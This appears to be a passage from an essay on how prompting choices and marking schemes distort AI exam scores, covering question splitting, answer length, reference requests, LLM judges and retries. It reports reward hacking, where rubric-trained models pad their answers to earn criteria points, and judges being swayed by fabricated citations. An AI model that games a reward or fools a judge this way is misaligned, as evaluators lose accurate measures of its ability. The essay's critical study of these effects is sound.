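A model's score on later parts of a question can depend on whether the researcher gives it the correct answers to earlier parts or has it use its own. Suppose a model gets part (a) right 70% of the time. It gets part (b) right 80% of the time if it starts from the correct answer to (a), and never otherwise. If it has to use its own answer to (a), it gets (b) right 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8). If the researcher supplies the correct answer, that rises to 80%, although the model is no better at the subject. Examiners often address this by giving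 credit for sound work that starts from an earlier mistake, and ScienceArena does too if the response contains a concrete intermediate result.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the effect of removing a model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages. They used the method of Laban and colleagues with five models, including newer ones. Delivering the question gradually still lowered scores, by 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5. The researchers then replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

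The average score rose by only 2.7 points, but scores on some types of task changed much more. They rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involve calling software functions and fell by 13.3 points on programming tasks, where earlier drafts are probably useful. On tasks scored as simply right or wrong, the change turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Some of those reversals would probably have happened in a rerun without the change.

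A reasonable policy for an exam is to include the scenario with every part and to remove the model's earlier answers only when the next part doesn't depend on them.

### Marks for issues that the researcher spotted

Breaking up an undivided question can raise the mark much more, because it may give the model part of the answer. Take a law problem worth 20 marks, with five issues worth 4 marks each. Suppose a model spots each issue with probability 0.6 and earns 75% of the marks on those it spots. Its expected mark is

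5 × 0.6 × 0.75 × 4 = 9

Now the researcher asks five separate questions, each of which names one issue. The model no longer has to spot anything, and its expected mark is

5 × 0.75 × 4 = 15

The model knows no more law than before. The extra 6 marks reward issue-spotting that the researcher did.

The difference is even larger if the study reports a pass or a fail. If the model earns exactly 3 marks on each issue it spots and the pass mark is 10, it has to spot four issues to pass. If it spots each issue independently of the others, it will pass in only 34% of attempts, compared with all of them when the issues are named.

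The real gain could be smaller, because the issues a model misses are probably the harder ones. If the model earned only half marks on those issues, its expected mark with all the issues named would be 13. The gain could also be larger, because separate questions can lead to fuller answers. If that raised the model's share of the marks from 75% to 85%, the expected mark would be 17.

A researcher can separate the effect of naming the issues from the effect of fuller answers by asking the model to list the issues, then asking about each item on its list. If the model lists 60% of the five issues and earns 85% of the four marks for each, it scores 10.2 marks (5 × 0.6 × 0.85 × 4). Fuller answers then account for 1.2 of the 8 marks gained by splitting the question, and naming the issues accounts for the other 6.8.

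Choi and colleagues did something close to this. They pasted each essay question into ChatGPT with a standard prompt. For the longer essays, they asked for an introduction and a table of contents, then for each section by its title. This let ChatGPT write more without telling it what the issues were. Three professors marked the answers blind, mixed in with real students' answers. They found the essays well organised, perhaps because of the section-by-section method, but ChatGPT clearly identified only one of the five issues in a Constitutional Law question. In the 20-mark example, spotting one issue in five would earn 3 marks, while a researcher who named all five in the prompt could have reported 15.

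Later work also treats finding a legal issue and resolving it as separate skills. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turns about 24,000 Korean court judgments into trees of issues. For example, whether an insurer must pay depends on whether the accident was sudden and had an external cause. The best of the 12 models tested on 300 of these cases, GPT-4.1, scored 5.71 out of 10. When a model missed or misjudged the smaller issues, it was much more likely to be wrong about the larger issue that depended on them. Naming a missed issue can therefore improve other parts of the answer too, which the example with five independent issues doesn't capture.

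Naming the issues also tells the model what to leave out. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian legal exams, graders complained that models drifted from the question. The researchers saw this as a weakness in issue-spotting and prioritisation, skills that human candidates practise because their time and space are limited.

Splitting a legal problem into parts can be useful because a model may succeed at one part and fail at another. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) therefore asks separate questions about the issue, the rule, its application and the remedies. Results for each part are informative as long as nobody presents their total as the mark for an undivided exam question.

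### When the model does the splitting

A model can also divide up the work itself, which leaves it to spot the issues. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recount the early history in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. In 2022, Wei and colleagues put worked examples with written reasoning in the prompt, and Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". Both methods produce a chain of thought, reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one. Least-to-most prompting adds more structure by breaking the problem into sub-questions that the model answers in order.

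Asking for written reasoning did not always help, even with early models. On 95 multiple-choice law questions, Choi and colleagues got 51 correct answers from ChatGPT with a simple prompt and 44 when they asked for a chain of reasoning. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.138).

Pushkin and colleagues tested the step-by-step sentence on grade-school maths problems with three small models from 2024. It raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 67.3% to 81.4%, but added only about 2 points for Qwen2.5 and for Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics. In one example without the sentence, Llama began with a wrong answer, reached the right figure and then returned to the wrong one. Mathstral wrote out its steps without being asked and got the answer right.

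Telling a model to reason in writing will appear to have little effect if the model does so anyway. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) show how much this can distort the comparison with direct answers, which they obtained in two ways. For a requested answer, they told the model to give only its final answer. For a forced answer, they wrote the opening of the reply themselves and cut the model off after 16 tokens.

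Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that they ran with its reasoning mode off, solved 398 competition maths problems under several versions of the prompt. The step-by-step sentence raised its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over requested answers, but by 16.0 over forced ones. When asked for the answer alone, it still wrote more than 16 tokens 79% of the time. If those long answers are as accurate as a chain of thought, and the short ones only as accurate as forced answers, the gain over requested answers should be about

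(1 − 0.79) × 16.0 = 3.4 points

which is close to the 2.7 that the researchers measured. So the instruction has lost much of its effect because the model already does most of what it asks for, while the reasoning itself remains valuable. The 16.0 is not a pure measure of that value either, since starting a reply for a model and cutting it short can change its answer in other ways.

According to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models of three leading developers. Adding "think step by step" to exam prompts for these models probably changes very little.

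### Do reasoning models still benefit from outside help?

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested whether models benefit when someone else supplies the steps. They wrote and hand-checked a list of steps for each of 1,433 factual questions. For example, to find which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, the steps are to list the founding members, find their capitals and pick the northernmost one. The models answered the question directly, worked through all the steps in one reply, or received each step in a separate call with the earlier answers filled in.

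The table shows accuracy in percent for two of the nine models on two of the six tests. GPT-5.1 ran with medium reasoning effort.

| Test | Model | Direct | All steps in one reply | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | Qwen2.5-72B | 31.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Bamboogle | GPT-5.1 | 84.6 | 87.8 | 87.0 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen2.5-72B | 23.0 | 25.8 | 26.2 |
| MuSiQue | GPT-5.1 | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 |

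Averaged over all six tests, GPT-5.1 gained 0.3 points when it worked through the steps in one reply and lost 3.7 when the steps were split into separate calls. It could evidently plan these questions well enough without help. The separate calls also left out the original question and the earlier steps, so the model had less chance to notice that an earlier answer made no sense.

Outside help can still matter when finding the steps is the hard part. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a reasoning model did better on maths tests when the prompt included sub-questions from a second model trained to write them. The researchers explain that these sub-questions directly give the model strategies for solving the problem, so the higher score partly reflects the second model's work.

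None of these experiments splits an essay question with hidden issues. The gain from splitting one depends on how many issues the model would have missed. In the 20-mark example, naming the issues adds 15 × (1 − s) marks, where s is the probability of spotting each one. That is 6 marks when s is 0.6, but less than 1 when s is 0.95. Current models probably spot more issues than ChatGPT did in 2022, so the gain has probably shrunk. A researcher can measure it for a particular exam by also giving the model the undivided question.

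## Do longer answers earn higher marks?

Splitting a question can raise the mark partly because the model writes more in total. A researcher can also get more text without splitting the question, by asking for a detailed answer or replying "expand on this". The extra text may deserve credit if it adds a correct point the model had left out or reasoning that leads it to a better conclusion. But the marker may also reward length or breadth when the additions are padding or guesses.

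### How a marking scheme can pay for guesses

Suppose an examiner gives one mark for each correct point and ignores mistakes. A model writes six statements, of which 70% are correct on average. When the researcher asks it to expand, it writes twelve, of which 50% are correct on average. The longer answer earns more on average, but it would earn less if the examiner took off half a mark for each error.

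| | Six statements | Twelve statements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Wrong | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Mark if errors cost nothing | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| Mark if each error costs half a mark | 3.3 | 3.0 |

If the first six statements stay the same, the other six contain 1.8 correct points and 4.2 errors, so only 30% of the added material is right. When an error costs c marks, adding a statement that is correct with probability p changes the expected mark by

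p − c(1 − p)

If a correct statement earns one mark and an error loses c marks, adding a statement raises the expected score only if its probability of being right, p, is greater than c/(1 + c). If errors lose no marks, even a wild guess is worth writing down. If each error loses half a mark, a statement needs a better than one in three chance of being right, so a 30% chance is just too low.

The 1.8 extra correct points are still evidence that the model could produce more than its first answer contained. If the exam tests how many causes of chest pain a candidate can recall, the longer answer may be the better measure. If it tests whether the candidate can tell likely causes from unlikely ones, an answer that is half wrong should not score higher.

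### Explaining a multiple-choice answer

Multiple-choice exams are marked only on the chosen option, so asking for an explanation can raise the score only if it leads the model to choose better. In March 2023, Flores-Cohaila, García-Vicente and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on the Peruvian National Licensing Medical Examination*, gave GPT-3.5 the 180 questions of the 2022 exam in three formats. It got 139 right (77%) when they asked for a lengthy explanation and 133 (74%) when they asked for the answer alone. It got 109 (61%) when they removed the answer options, but that task is harder whatever the length of the reply.

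The gap of six questions is too small to show that explaining helped, because some answers would change between two runs of the same prompt. If, for instance, 20 answers had changed from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The researchers also retried a question up to three times when the reply was unclear, and they may have done so more often in one format than another.

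The prompt's wording is another problem. It called for the "correct answer/explanation", in that order, and an explanation written after the answer can't improve it. The prompt also included instructions to analyse the question and determine what was being assessed, so even the short format was not a minimal prompt.

All three scores were above the pass mark of 95 questions, so GPT-3.5 passed regardless of the format. The abstract reports only the highest score, 77%.

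### Do markers reward length itself?

Human graders often give longer student essays higher marks. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports a correlation of .71 between human scores and word counts in one collection of essays, but only .18 in another. Students who know more may also write more, so the correlation doesn't prove bias.

*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) compares the scores that humans and 18 models gave to essays. Across seven essay topics, human scores correlated with length at .58 to .80, and the models' scores depended less on length. Length still correlated with human scores at .64 after the researchers controlled for the median model score. Either the human markers were rewarding length, or the models were missing some quality that the longer essays had.

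A more direct test is to pad an answer and see whether the marker prefers it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) does this with five language models as judges. In some pairs of answers, the longer one added only filler, while in others it was more complete. On a scale where zero means no preference, three judges favoured the padded answers by 0.24 to 0.44, while Claude slightly preferred the unpadded ones, at −0.12. These four judges also preferred the more complete answer in 88% to 100% of the other pairs, so a judge can be good at recognising completeness and still reward padding.

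*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that models tended to favour longer answers when judging creative writing, and that their choices matched people's less often when people preferred the shorter answer.

A detailed rubric may help keep judges from rewarding length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six models marked six sets of answers against a rubric. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical correlation of .60 to .74. But the three sets written by Sonnet 5 had almost the same average score as the three by GPT-5.6 Luna (0.868 and 0.875), although Sonnet 5's answers were about 520 characters long and Luna's about 230. The paper concludes that the judges gave marks for the criteria an answer covered. That is plausible, but different models wrote the long and short answers, so extra marks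 for length could have made up for weaker content. Even the longer answers were only about a paragraph, so the results provide little evidence about essays.

Researchers can also tell the marker what to ignore. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) instructs a model judge not to reward length, headings or confident wording by themselves, and to credit extra content only if it is correct, relevant and not repetitive. Researchers could give human examiners the same instructions.

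### Length in medical tests marked by rubric

Recent medical tests provide the best evidence on the effect of asking for more detail. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, had two models answer 406 clinical questions under prompts that asked for a concise, default or detailed response. The median answer grew from about 500 characters with the concise prompt to 1,900 with the detailed one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max.

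Scores rose by an average of 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters in an answer, on a scale where 1 is full marks. At that rate, asking for a detailed answer instead of a concise one would raise the score by 0.08 to 0.10. A single safety-critical error forfeits all the points for a question, but such errors were rare.

Zhao and colleagues point out that their figure combines the effects of length and content. To separate them, someone would have to check whether the added statements were correct and useful, or remove the filler and mark the answers again.

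HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations, raises the same difficulty. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with positive points for what a good reply should contain and negative points for what it should avoid. A model judge decides which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the positive points available. A longer reply has more chances to earn positive points.

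In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company therefore adjusts the scores for length:

adjusted score = raw score − r × (L − 2,000)/500

Here L is the reply's length in characters, and r is 2.99 percentage points for the main version of the test. Replies shorter than 2,000 characters gain points. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Mean length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
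|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |

Of the four models, GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score and the lowest score after adjusting for length. Whether it ranks first or last depends on how much an extra 500 characters should lower a score.

The choice of length adjustment can determine whether a gain remains. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports that extra medical training raised one model's HealthBench score by 10.0 points, while its average answer grew by 1,810 characters. After a deduction of 1.47 points per 500 extra characters, the gain was 4.6 points. OpenAI uses that rate for HealthBench Professional, a separate test based on clinicians' requests. Its rate for the main HealthBench test is 2.99, which would subtract 10.8 points and eliminate the gain. The MeditronFO scores came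 from a different judge, so it isn't clear that either rate is right for them.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts for length in a test where a judge picks the better of two replies. The researchers fit a statistical model to predict the judge's choices from length and other inputs, then use it to estimate what the judge would have chosen if both replies had been equally long. The adjusted results agree better with human preferences.

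Both methods can take away marks that a model deserves. If a reply is longer because it contains more correct and useful information, adjusting for length also removes some of the credit for that information. OpenAI acknowledges that longer answers may be better when the additions are valuable.

Some developers also use rubrics to train models, which shows what point-by-point marking encourages. In *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Heo, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model in two ways. In one version, a judge scored each criterion separately and added up the points. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating.

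Separate scoring led to answers about twice as long. On HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset, the raw score was 56.19 with separate scoring and 50.50 with the overall rating. Adjusting for length reversed the order, with 3.82 for separate scoring and 31.94 for the overall rating. Heo and colleagues suggest that an overall rating stops rising once further points in an answer no longer change the judge's overall assessment, whereas separate scoring gives credit for every point.

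*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar pattern. As answers nearly tripled in length during training, they met more of the criteria that require something to be present. Length had essentially no relationship with meeting the criteria that require something to be absent. Each added claim brings some risk of error, so under a rubric with few deductions, a longer answer can earn a higher mark despite containing more mistakes, as in the example with twelve statements.

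### When the exam itself sets a length

Asking a model for a certain length is fair when the exam sets that length and the candidates know it. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) worked within such limits in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. In summer 2023, they used 33 invented student accounts to submit 63 scripts written by GPT-4 to take-home exams for five psychology modules at the University of Reading. Three modules required four short answers of up to 200 words each, and two required a 1,500-word essay. Students could consult books and the internet. The markers did not know about the study and also had 1,134 real submissions to grade.

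When the researchers gave GPT-4 the word limits, its short answers were too long and its essays too short. After some testing, they instead asked for 160 words for short answers and 2,000 for essays. If an essay was still much too short, they typed "Please continue your response" until it was about the right length, then joined the pieces without adding transitions.

The researchers removed any reference lists but left the rest of the text unchanged, and they discarded no answers. One essay question asked students to find a well-designed object and explain why the design worked. For that script, the researchers chose a revolving door, so GPT-4 did not have to find an object.

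Markers flagged four of the 63 AI-written scripts for suspected misconduct of any kind, and only two of those flags mentioned AI. On average, the unflagged scripts scored about five percentage points, or half a grade band, higher than the students' work. Only 16% of the student submissions beat the median AI grade on their module.

Scarfe and colleagues also compared the AI scripts in each module with random groups of the same number of student scripts. In four modules, the AI scripts had the higher median almost every time. In the fifth, a final-year essay module with only three AI scripts, they had the higher median 19% of the time. The overall figure of 83.4% is close to the plain average of the five results, so it apparently gives those three essays as much weight as the 16 scripts in each of the largest modules.

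The study can't show how much the requests about length contributed to GPT-4's marks. Every prompt set a word target, so there were no answers written without one to compare. Every prompt also asked for references to academic literature, which may also have affected the marks. The researchers used "Please continue your response" only for essays, and GPT-4 did better than the students in one essay module and worse in the other. Joining the pieces without transitions may even have lowered its marks.

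Asking the model for more text is not a serious fault in this study, which aimed to find out whether AI-written work would get through a real exam system. A student who cheats can see the word count and ask for more too. The requests also make the comparison with honest students fairer, because everyone was writing to the same limit. The limit is part of the exam's instructions, so even a minimal prompt should include it.

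The researchers also asked GPT-4 to continue an essay because it was short. They did not judge the essay's quality or say what was missing, so GPT-4 got no hint about the content.

When an exam sets no length, candidates use the marks available and the time they have to judge how much to write. A prompt can state both without giving the model an advantage. Asking for the fullest possible answer does give it an advantage, because a student with fifteen minutes has to choose which points to make, while a model can write down all of them.

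## What does asking for references change?

Some of Hargreaves's markers would have rewarded citations, but ChatGPT sometimes invented sources. Adding "give references" to an exam prompt can change the mark in four ways. The marking scheme may reserve marks for citations. The model may write a different answer, often a longer one. It may invent sources. The request may also start a web search, which turns a closed-book exam into an open-book one.

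### Marks reserved for citation

Some exams require references, and an answer without them can fail no matter how good it is. *Rapid review on GenAI in nursing education* describes a Swedish study in which Christiansen and colleagues gave ChatGPT a nursing exam on palliative care. Some of its answers were excellent, while others were thin or wrong. A student who copied ChatGPT's answers and added references might still have passed.

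As with length, asking a model for references gives it no advantage if candidates know that references earn marks. But if the exam paper doesn't mention references, the model gets a hint about what the marker may like, while candidates had to guess. Scarfe and colleagues asked for references in every prompt, so they had no answers produced without the request for comparison.

Lee, Campbell and colleagues (2024) made such a comparison in *Evaluating ChatGPT Responses on Atrial Fibrillation for Patient Education*, using patients' questions rather than an exam. They took 16 common questions about atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, from the American Heart Association and asked GPT-3.5 each one four times, changing only the opening instruction.

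| Opening instruction | Mean words per answer | Answers with references |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 0 of 16 |
| A patient is asking, so use suitable language | 59.9 | 0 of 16 |
| A physician is asking, so use expert language | 73.5 | 0 of 16 |
| Include statistics and cite published literature | 118.8 | 3 of 16 |

The researchers compared each answer with the association's own. A "correct" answer contained all the association's information and no errors, and a "perfect" one also contained the requested references or statistics. Of the 64 answers, 55 were correct and three were perfect.

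The instruction to cite literature produced significantly more "perfect" answers, but this was almost guaranteed because the definition of "perfect" depends on extra material that only that instruction requested. Asking for statistics and references made the answers 71% longer than giving no instruction did, but the share of answers that were at least correct did not differ significantly between the four instructions. With 16 answers per instruction and about 90% of them already correct, the study could have detected only a large improvement in accuracy.

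All three references were real. The researchers typed the instruction only once, before the first question, which may be why GPT-3.5 did not follow it in 13 answers.

### Nine chatbots with and without the request

Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026), in *Trust, truth and transparency*, better isolated the effect of asking for references. In August 2025, they asked nine chatbots six patient questions about surgery, once as written and once with "Please provide references" added. They rated the quality of each source from 1 to 5 and counted references that were invented or irrelevant.

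| Chatbot | References per answer, not asked | References per answer, asked | Source quality, not asked | Source quality, asked | Invented or irrelevant, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0 | 12.3 | – | 2.39 | 1.9% |
| ChatGPT-5 Think | 10.7 | 14.3 | 4.48 | 4.49 | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 4.2 | – | 4.35 | 10% |
| DeepSeek DeepThink | 0 | 4.7 | – | 4.37 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.3 | 11.0 | 3.48 | 3.74 | 0% |
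| Grok 3 | 0 | 4.8 | – | 4.28 | 33.6% |
| Grok 4 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 3.18 | 3.72 | 0% |
| Perplexity Research | 31.0 | 46.0 | 3.78 | 4.28 | 0% |
| Perplexity Search | 9.3 | 17.7 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 0% |

Asking for references significantly raised the number given by six of the nine chatbots. Quality before and after the request could be compared in only five, because the other four cited nothing until asked. Of those five, only Perplexity Research improved significantly. Grok 4's average quality rose slightly more, but it gave far fewer references and the change was not significant.

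Each chatbot answered only six questions under each condition, so the percentages for individual chatbots are rough. The researchers rated the sources, not the answers, so the results don't show whether asking for references improved the medical information.

All the invented or irrelevant references came from the four chatbots that cited nothing until asked. Web search probably explains much of this. A chatbot that has retrieved web pages can cite them, while one that answers without searching has to reconstruct references from what it learned in training.

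### When the request starts a web search

ChatGPT-5 gave no references until asked, and then cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. This suggests that the request made it search the web. If so, the two versions of the prompt differed in more than the request, because the model answered one from memory and could look things up for the other.

Suppose a model can answer 70% of an exam's questions from memory and can find the answers to half of the rest by searching. With search, its score rises from 70% to 85% (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5), although it knows no more about the subject. The higher score measures knowledge combined with skill at finding and using sources. If the exam is old, the search may also find the official answers.

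Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Search Arena* that search affects how people rate answers. Visitors to their website put a question to two anonymous chatbots and voted for the better reply. A model without search did worse than models with search on the questions visitors asked there. On a general chat site, a model with search did about as well overall as models without it, and better on factual questions. Both comparisons used visitors' votes rather than exam marks.

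*Learning Tools Using ChatGPT in the Biochemistry Class* comes closer to an exam. In one condition, the researchers entered biochemistry exam questions into GPT-3.5 unchanged. In another, they added definitions and other text from Google, along with output from other tools. Any difference between the two conditions would reflect the combined effect of this help, including the researchers' skill in choosing it, so it would not isolate the effect of search.

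It is fair to compare a model that uses search with candidates who also had the internet, as in many take-home exams. For a closed-book exam, the researcher should switch search off. To isolate the effect of asking for references, the researcher has to use the same search setting with and without the request.

Even with search, a reference may not show where an answer came from. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) mentions a study by Dassen and colleagues of systems that retrieve documents before answering. Up to 57% of the citations were added after the model had already produced its answer. In such cases, asking for references changes the answer's appearance more than its content.

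### How many references are wrong?

Studies of invented references use different methods. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models that had no search access for references in four academic fields, then checked them against three scholarly databases. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems with search gave as sources. They counted an address as invented if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. *GhostCite* (2026) covers 13 models and examines whether search helps. Naser also describes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by hand.

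| Study | Search | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder, 2023 | No | Invented references | 55% for GPT-3.5, 18% for GPT-4 |
| Naser, strict matching | No | References with no match | 11% to 57% |
| Naser, looser matching | No | References with no match | 9% to 24% |
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | Invented web addresses | 3% to 13% |
| Rao and colleagues | Yes | All addresses that did not work | 5% to 18% |
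| *GhostCite* | Varied | Invalid references | 14% to 95% |

Naser's headline figures come from the strict test, but those from the looser test are probably more accurate. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that passed only the looser test, and it found that 71 were real. The choice of test matters a great deal for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose rate falls from 56.8% to 22.8% under the looser one.

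About three quarters of the references that failed the looser test were distorted versions of real titles, and about 14% resembled nothing in the databases. So models misdescribe real works more often than they invent new ones.

Naser also found that every model did worse when asked for "recent" references than when asked for "seminal" ones, probably because the training text mentions older, famous works more often. When Naser raised the same topics without asking for references, none of the models gave any formal references. According to *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), demanding an exact number of references can also lead a model to supply unsupported entries that fit the format instead of admitting uncertainty.

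Search seems to help, but it does not guarantee that references are real. It had no consistent effect in *GhostCite*. In tests by Rao and colleagues, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro built for long research reports gave 113 web addresses per question, and 13.3% of them were apparently invented. A tool that let models check their own links reduced the share of dead links to below 1%. But a working link shows only that the page exists, and Rao and colleagues did not test whether the pages supported the claims.

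Most of the models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, but progress has been uneven. On the looser test, GPT-5-mini had a lower rate than the older GPT-4o-mini (9.3% against 16.7%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 had a higher rate than Claude Haiku 3.5 (22.8% against 19.2%).

Even a low rate adds up over a long answer. If 9% of a model's references are wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance that an essay with ten references contains at least one bad one is

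1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 61%

### Do markers reward references they have not checked?

The tendency to trust a statement because it comes with a source is often called authority bias. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested it in a randomised experiment. They had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some people saw no links, while others saw one or five, either relevant or taken at random from earlier questions. People trusted answers with links more, even when the links were random, though they trusted answers with relevant links most. They trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one. People checked the links in fewer than 10% of the answers that had any.

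Miroyan and colleagues similarly found that, in Search Arena votes, irrelevant citations had almost the same positive association with winning as citations that supported the text (coefficients of 0.273 and 0.285). These are correlations, so answers with many citations may also have been better in other ways.

Citations seem to impress experts less. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that researchers had made between pairs of AI answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 3.5 percentage points, while a greater variety of sources raised it by 1.8. In a smaller set of 169 choices, experts also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. *SciArena* (2025), which presents the larger set of choices, reports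 that the researchers preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations.

An examiner probably resembles these researchers more than the visitors to Search Arena, but an examiner with a hundred scripts to mark may not open many sources. Peer reviewers are also experts, and they miss invented references. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) mentions more than 100 in papers published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

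None of these people were marking exams. The models in experiments on machine judges had a task closer to marking, which was to choose the better of two answers. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs that a judge had ranked correctly, then added authoritative references to the worse answer and removed them from the better one. This reversed 28.2% of GPT-3.5's correct choices, but 10.6% of DeepSeek-R1's, 5.6% of o4-mini's and 3.1% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

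Some reversals would happen even without a fake citation, because judges don't always make the same choice when they see the same pair of answers twice. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) also measured how often judges repeat their choice. ChatGPT made the same choice 91% of the time when asked again, but only 66% of the time after the researchers added a fake citation. For GPT-4-Turbo, the citation made almost no difference (86% and 85%). Fake books and quotations swayed the judges more than fake web addresses.

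Newer judges are also affected. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, added fabricated citations and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and left the right answers plain. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8% of the time, and Gemma 4 26B only 51.0%, about what guessing would give. The paper reports no results for the answers without these additions. But in another test on questions from the same source, with the wrong answers worded confidently and the right ones hesitantly, Claude got 99.0% and Gemma 92.8%. The judges could evidently recognise most of the right answers, so the citations and jargon probably caused most of the errors.

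Warning the judge about fake authority raised Claude's accuracy to 90.6% and Gemma's to 74.8%. A researcher who uses a model to mark exam answers can easily add such a warning to the model's instructions.

References can also fail to help, or do harm. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports that adding genuine references to answers did not raise the scores from GPT-4o-mini, which often marked answers down for "unnecessary" references. When Khurana and colleagues attached fabricated citations to true statements, the error rates of seven models rose by 3 to 22 percentage points, partly because the models rejected facts they would otherwise have accepted. A model used to mark exams might likewise reject a correct answer because its citations are fabricated.

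### Three ways to mark the same answer

How much a request for references changes the mark depends on what the marker does with them. Take the question about Ann's lost letter of acceptance. Suppose a model's answer under English law earns 4 of the 6 marks for legal content, and the scheme offers another 4 marks for references, one for each. The answer cites four cases:

- *Adams v Lindsell* (1818), correctly, as the origin of the postal rule.
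- *Household Fire Insurance v Grant* (1879), correctly, as a case where a lost letter still made a contract.
- *Holwell Securities v Hughes* (1974), wrongly, as a case that applied the rule. The court in fact refused to apply it.
- A Court of Appeal decision that does not exist.

A marker who ignores the references gives the text 4 out of 6. One who credits them without checking gives 8 out of 10, and one who checks each one gives 6 out of 10. The table compares these marks with those for the same text with no references and with four invented ones.

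| Version of the answer | Ignore references | Credit their presence | Check each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No references | 67% | 40% | 40% |
| The four cases above | 67% | 80% | 60% |
| Four invented cases | 67% | 80% | 40% |

Asking for references therefore adds nothing, 40 points or 20 points to the mark for the same legal content, depending on how the marker treats them. If the marker credits references without checking them, the model gains as much by inventing four cases as by citing four real ones. A stricter marker might also deduct a mark for the invented case, which would reduce 60% to 50%.

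Markers can reasonably ignore references if the exam tests only whether candidates can apply the law. If it also tests whether they can support an argument with authority, the mark is meaningful only if markers check the references, including what each source says. A marker who confirmed only that the cases exist would also credit *Holwell*, for a total of 70%.

Software can do part of this work. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) proposes checking the references in student dissertations in stages. Database lookups and web searches often expose completely invented references, but references that mix real and false details are harder to catch. Someone has to know the case or read the judgment to find the mistake about *Holwell*.

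## What happens when the researcher asks again or picks the best answer?

Asking for more detail or for references changes what a model writes in a single attempt. A researcher can also ask the same question several times and then choose which answer to score. The result depends on how the researcher chooses, and some methods can raise the score but never lower it.

One such rule is to ask again only when the first answer was wrong. Suppose a model answers a share a of the exam correctly. Asking again turns a share r of its wrong answers right and a share s of its right answers wrong. If the researcher repeats every question, the new score is

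a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r

If the researcher repeats only the questions that the model got wrong, the new score is

a + (1 − a)r

which can't be lower than a, because no right answer is ever at risk. A model that gets each question right in 60% of runs will score about 60% however often it sits the whole exam. With one retry after each error, it will score 84% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6). The extra 24 points come from the answer key, which told the researcher when to ask again. A user who doesn't know the answer has no such signal.

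### A second try at 49 medical questions

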